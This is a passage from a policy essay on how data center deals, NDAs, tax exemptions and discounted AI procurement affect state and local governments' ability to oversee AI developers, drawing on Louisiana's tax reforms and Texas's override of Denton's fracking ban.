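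Comparing states can't settle the question, because only three of the fifty have such laws and one more law could reverse the pattern. A better study would look at how legislators' votes on AI bills changed after a company announced a data center in their district, and compare that with the change among legislators whose districts got none. If support fell from 60 to 50 percent in the first group and from 60 to 57 percent in the second, the data centers would account for a drop of about 7 points, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

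Developers choose friendly districts, so the fairest comparison would be between the districts they chose and those they shortlisted and then rejected. NDAs hide most shortlists, so researchers would have to obtain them through records requests. They would also need a measure of how strict each bill is. *Regulating AI* (2026) sorts state AI policies by theme, and its category for policies that aim to compete with other states would help identify bills written to attract companies. Researchers could test whether enforcement weakens even where the law stays the same by counting how often attorneys general demand documents from AI developers.

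Officials may also protect investment that they only hope to receive. In May 2026 Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, vetoed new rules for AI data centers because of the risk to the state's competitiveness (Mackie, 2026, *Vermont Blocks AI Data Center Bill*). Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a moratorium on data centers because it made no exception for one project in Jay, a town that had lost its paper mill (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*). Neither veto was about how to regulate AI models. But if one project can decide the fate of a statewide bill, a study should look for the effects of single projects as well as total investment.

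### Confidentiality in safety reporting

Officials who have kept a developer's secrets for years might come to treat safety reports as secrets too. The frontier laws already keep incident reports out of public records, though for a better reason than most NDAs have. Virginia's HB 1521 is closer to an NDA. Companies that let AI control critical infrastructure would file yearly statements in a public registry, but the registry would omit anything a company identified as confidential. Amazon's agreement with Pima County similarly covered what Amazon marked confidential. Many business regulations contain such clauses, so the resemblance does not prove that one came from the other.

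Existing contracts could do more direct harm by discouraging local officials from reporting AI incidents. Suppose the company's site manager tells a city manager that someone has stolen equipment holding an AI model. The frontier laws require the developer to report certain incidents, but they don't require the city to report anything. An NDA like the one in Coweta, Oklahoma, which covers everything either side provides and has no end date, could make the city manager afraid to call state officials. A court would probably refuse to punish a call about public safety, but the city manager would have to decide whether to call before any court ruled. California's law protects company staff who report serious dangers, but not city managers. No case of this kind has become public. A one-sentence exception in the NDA for reports to public authorities would solve the problem.

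A state that signs secrecy agreements about land can still sign public agreements about AI safety. The attorney general published the OpenAI agreement, which has no clause forbidding the office to disclose what OpenAI reports.

### Officials without technical staff

The Federation of American Scientists interviewed local officials about data centers and found that nearly all of those who handled the projects relied on informal calls to colleagues elsewhere. Even experienced officials had learned only in the previous six months that community benefit agreements were an option. Water utilities complained that they had no standard reports from each facility, so they couldn't check water use against what the company had promised. A government that can't check a data center's water use is unlikely to be able to check a developer's tests of whether a model could help build a weapon.

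Infrastructure deals may worsen this shortage by taking up staff time and reducing tax revenue, but they did not create it. Fixing it would cost little compared with the lost revenue. Ten specialists at $250,000 a year each would cost $2.5 million a year, about 1.5 percent of the $165 million a year that Meta's Louisiana tax exemption is worth. A state that spends nothing on such staff is making a choice about its priorities, even if it gave up revenue to attract a data center.

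States can also make companies pay for oversight, as New York does to fund its new office. Under its agreement with California, OpenAI reimburses the attorney general for outside experts, but only to review certain corporate changes, such as a new owner or a move of its headquarters out of the state, and not to test models.

### Contracts and reforms that favor the company

Agreements that freeze local rules mostly cover land use and taxes, so a new state law on AI models would not breach them. They matter more if officials try to oversee AI through the data center. For example, if officials tried to amend a signed tax contract to require the company to name the AI developers using the data center, the company could refuse.

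Louisiana's treatment of older tax contracts suggests that governments are more willing to change them when the company wants the change. The state's industrial tax exemption program reduces property taxes for manufacturers. Before 2016, a state board granted exemptions without consulting the parishes and school boards that lost the revenue. Governor John Bel Edwards then issued orders that cut the exemption from 100 to 80 percent, required companies to create jobs and gave local bodies a say in granting exemptions. By 2021 the reforms were bringing in more than $280 million a year in additional property tax, including $113 million for schools, according to *Louisiana Industrial Tax Exemption Reforms Net Parish Governments $282 Million*, by the energy finance research group IEEFA.

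Governor Jeff Landry reversed much of this on February 21, 2024. The Conversation's *Louisiana governor makes it easier for companies to receive lucrative tax breaks* (2024) explains that his order removed the school boards' veto and the job requirement. Local and state industrial boards now review each application, and the governor decides when the boards disagree. News From The States' *Landry removes job requirements, trumps local authority for industrial tax breaks* (2024) reported that Landry signed the order at a lunch held by the Louisiana Association of Business and Industry. The setting suggests that business welcomed the order, but it does not prove that business wrote it.

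Louisiana Economic Development's *ITEP Emergency Rule* (2024) put Landry's order into effect in April 2024. It argued that a delay would hurt local governments' finances as well as businesses, although the change took away local governments' power to refuse exemptions. Landry issued another order in March 2025. Bloomberg Tax's *Louisiana Governor Issues Executive Order on Industrial Tax Exemption Program* (2025) reports that it kept the standard exemption at 80 percent but allowed more for projects above $500 million. Deloitte's *Louisiana modifies industrial ad valorem tax exemption* explains that companies could also drop their promises about jobs and payroll from existing contracts, even those not up for renewal.

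The program does not cover data centers, so it is relevant only by analogy. Edwards's reform lasted only eight years because it depended on executive orders, which the next governor could replace. New York's halt to data center permits and Pennsylvania's ban on NDAs have the same weakness. The three frontier AI laws are harder to weaken, because that would take a vote of the legislature or an act of Congress.

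### Governments that buy the same companies' AI

On September 10, 2026, OpenAI announced a discount for federal agencies and every state, local and tribal government. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), the license, normally $15 per user per month, is free, and usage costs half the normal price. The offer runs until the end of 2028 and has no minimum commitment. About 23 million government employees could now get ChatGPT, and more than a million of them already have access.

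A city with 1,000 users would save $180,000 a year on licenses. If it also paid $100,000 a year for usage at half price, its annual bill would rise from $100,000 to $380,000 when the offer ended, assuming OpenAI returned to its standard prices. By then, staff might have built their work around the product. Georgia's revenue department has used it to cut the time for digitizing a tax form from up to two weeks to 15 minutes, and few managers would want to return to the slower process.

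Nothing suggests that OpenAI ties the discount to data center approvals or AI bills, and an offer open to every government can't reward a particular one. An attorney general who wants to sue a company can usually do so even if the tax department uses its software. An AI regulator would have a greater conflict of interest if it used OpenAI's model to summarize incident reports, because it would be relying on a company it regulates to read complaints about that company. It could avoid this by using another developer's model or having its staff read the reports.

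The larger problem is that shutting down a model could harm a government that relies on it. OpenAI is also offering governments discounted access to Daybreak Blue, its system for cyber defenders, and suggests using it to protect utilities and emergency services. If a state's water systems came to depend on Daybreak Blue, an official with the power to order a dangerous model offline would have to weigh the danger against the loss of the state's own defenses. Governments could reduce this risk by keeping a second supplier and practicing a shutdown.

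Buying AI also helps with oversight. Officials who use a model every day learn how it fails, and a large customer can demand things a regulator cannot, such as prompt notice of a security breach. None of the terms OpenAI announced includes such notice, but a state could ask for it before signing.

### Denton and the appeal to a higher government

In November 2014, 59 percent of voters in Denton, Texas, chose to ban fracking in the city. Denton was the first city with large oil or gas deposits to do so, according to ALEC (2015), which had suggested that the legislature might respond. The legislature responded with HB 40, which the House approved by 125 votes to 20 and Governor Greg Abbott signed on May 18, 2015. Abbott argued that Texas had to avoid a "patchwork of local regulations" (Texas Tribune, *Abbott Signs Denton Fracking Bill*, 2015).

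HB 40 gave the state control of oil and gas operations. Cities could still regulate surface activity, but only if their rules were "commercially reasonable" and did not effectively prohibit drilling, according to National Law Review's *Texas Bans Fracking Bans* (2015). The city told the Texas Tribune (2015) and other news outlets that its ban had become unenforceable, though it would keep regulating surface activity. The council repealed the ban that June, according to Ballotpedia's *Texas House Bill 40 (2015)*.

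A similar test for AI would let states regulate details but never stop a model, since a rule that stopped one would effectively prohibit it. Denton also shows the risk of relying on local votes, because its ban lasted about seven months despite support from a large majority.

Most states have not overridden local limits on data centers the way Texas overrode Denton's fracking ban with HB 40. Governor Greg Abbott, who signed that law, called in August 2026 for a halt to grid approvals for data centers. Christian Britschgi argues in Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) that companies should not expect state governments to protect them from local restrictions, because states and localities are tightening the rules together. States may treat the two industries differently because many Texans receive oil and gas royalties, while data centers threaten to raise nearly everyone's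 electricity bill.

Britschgi thinks the industry's best hope is the federal government, which could override local zoning, as the Telecommunications Act of 1996 did in part for communications networks. Trump wrote in August 2026 that communities that reject data centers will end up "backwards and poor". But MultiState (2026) found that federal policy on data centers had so far had little effect on state lawmakers, even in states friendly to Trump, and that 27 states were considering legislation on very large electricity customers.

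For AI laws, the companies' appeal to Congress is a closer parallel to Denton. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would both override some state rules, and a single federal vote could override Illinois's audit rules as HB 40 overrode Denton's ban. But this route does not depend on infrastructure deals, because AI developers would want uniform rules even if they built no data centers.

### After the data center is built

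The economist Raymond Vernon argued in 1971 that bargaining power shifts to the host government once a multinational company has invested, because the company's assets are tied to the place. Miklian applies this idea to data centers. Before construction, a company can wait without losing much. Google's proposed data center in Luxembourg stayed suspended for years while the company kept its options open. After construction, a company needs the local utility and permits, and it can't move the building.

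The more a company would lose by leaving, the more power the host government has over it. Suppose a building costs $200 million and loses its value evenly over twenty years, while the servers inside cost $800 million and lose theirs evenly over five. The site is worth $1 billion when it opens, but only $150 million at the end of the fifth year, just before the company buys new servers. The company could also move working servers elsewhere, so its actual loss in the early years would be smaller than the site's full value. The host has the most power soon after the opening, and less as the servers age, until the company replaces them. A long electricity contract with minimum payments gives the host more power, because the company must pay even if it leaves.

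A settlement in Louisiana gives some support to Vernon's argument. While its first campus there was under construction, Meta agreed that its subsidiaries would pay $331 million towards power costs. But Meta was also seeking seven more gas plants, so it may have agreed in order to get those plants, rather than because it could not easily abandon the campus.

The changes states made in 2026 mostly affect future projects. According to McGuireWoods, Arizona froze its data center tax break for three years, Illinois paused new incentive agreements, and Ohio's governor suspended incentives. Arizona's law, as given in ION Analytics' *DWM Data Center Legislative Tracker* (2026), bars tax relief only for new data centers. Existing ones keep their terms, which is the opposite of what Vernon's argument predicts. Rules on electricity rates, such as Oklahoma's new requirement that data centers have separate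 terms, could more easily affect existing data centers, because a utility commission can usually revise rates.

Even a powerful government may have little control over the AI in the data centers it hosts. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Veld and Baker, 2025) reviewed 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 percent of them, weighted by investment. It concludes that building data centers locally does not guarantee a country control if foreign companies run them. A state could gain some control through the operators, which can enforce its rules on the AI companies that rent from them. For example, it could require operators within its borders to report customers that train frontier models. Operators would find this requirement hard to escape once they had a billion-dollar building in the state.

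### What the fights have produced

The political fights over data centers have also given governments information they lacked. *Data Centers Legislative Trends* (2026), from the National Conference of State Legislatures, reports that in 2025 states began proposing laws to require regular reports on data centers' energy and water use. New Jersey's governor vetoed one that year, but Nebraska enacted one in 2026. An AI regulator could use the energy figures to find sites large enough for frontier training, but lawmakers wrote these bills to protect the grid, so a state would have to give the regulator access.

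Legislators have also become better informed. *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (North Dakota Legislature, 2026), a July memo by legislative staff, describes how other states handle NDAs, tax incentives, power costs and community agreements. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) tracked bills for an environmental justice group and found that the share creating or increasing incentives fell from 32 percent in the previous count to 11 percent in the 2026 legislatures. Legislators who have learned to distrust a company's job figures may also question its safety claims. Their technical knowledge is less useful for overseeing AI, because an expert on water permits or electricity rates still needs help to judge a test of how well a model can write malicious software.

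### Whether voters will ask about the AI

Most of the public's demands concern data centers rather than AI models. All 42 local ballot questions in November 2026 were about data centers, and none addressed what the companies should do about their models. Most of the state measures that the Federation of American Scientists reviewed deal with who pays for power, water and the grid. Virginia regulated data centers and postponed AI bills in the same session, so anger about data centers does not automatically lead to rules for AI.

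Bernard describes the local fights over data centers as converging with a broader backlash against AI. Local officials told the Federation that specific complaints about noise and air pollution had turned into blanket opposition over six to twelve months. At least one federal bill connects the two issues by proposing to ban exports of AI chips to countries without protections similar to those in the bill, according to S&P Global (2026). People who oppose every data center may oppose AI itself or may just not want one nearby, and votes on data centers don't show which.

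Companies could meet voters' most common demands by paying for their own power plants and using less water. That could end much of the opposition to data centers without changing how the companies develop AI. In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Turner Lee and West (2026) argue that officials need to hold the companies accountable as well as pause construction. A moratorium gives a council time to do that, but the council will learn nothing about the companies' AI models if it spends that time on setbacks and noise limits.

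Virginia will be an early test of whether support for regulating data centers extends to regulating AI. A committee there carried the chatbot and insurance bills over to 2027, when many of the legislators who voted to regulate data centers will have to decide on them. The threat to the state's broadband money may still be in force then, so another delay could be a response to that threat and would not prove that voters care only about their electricity bills.
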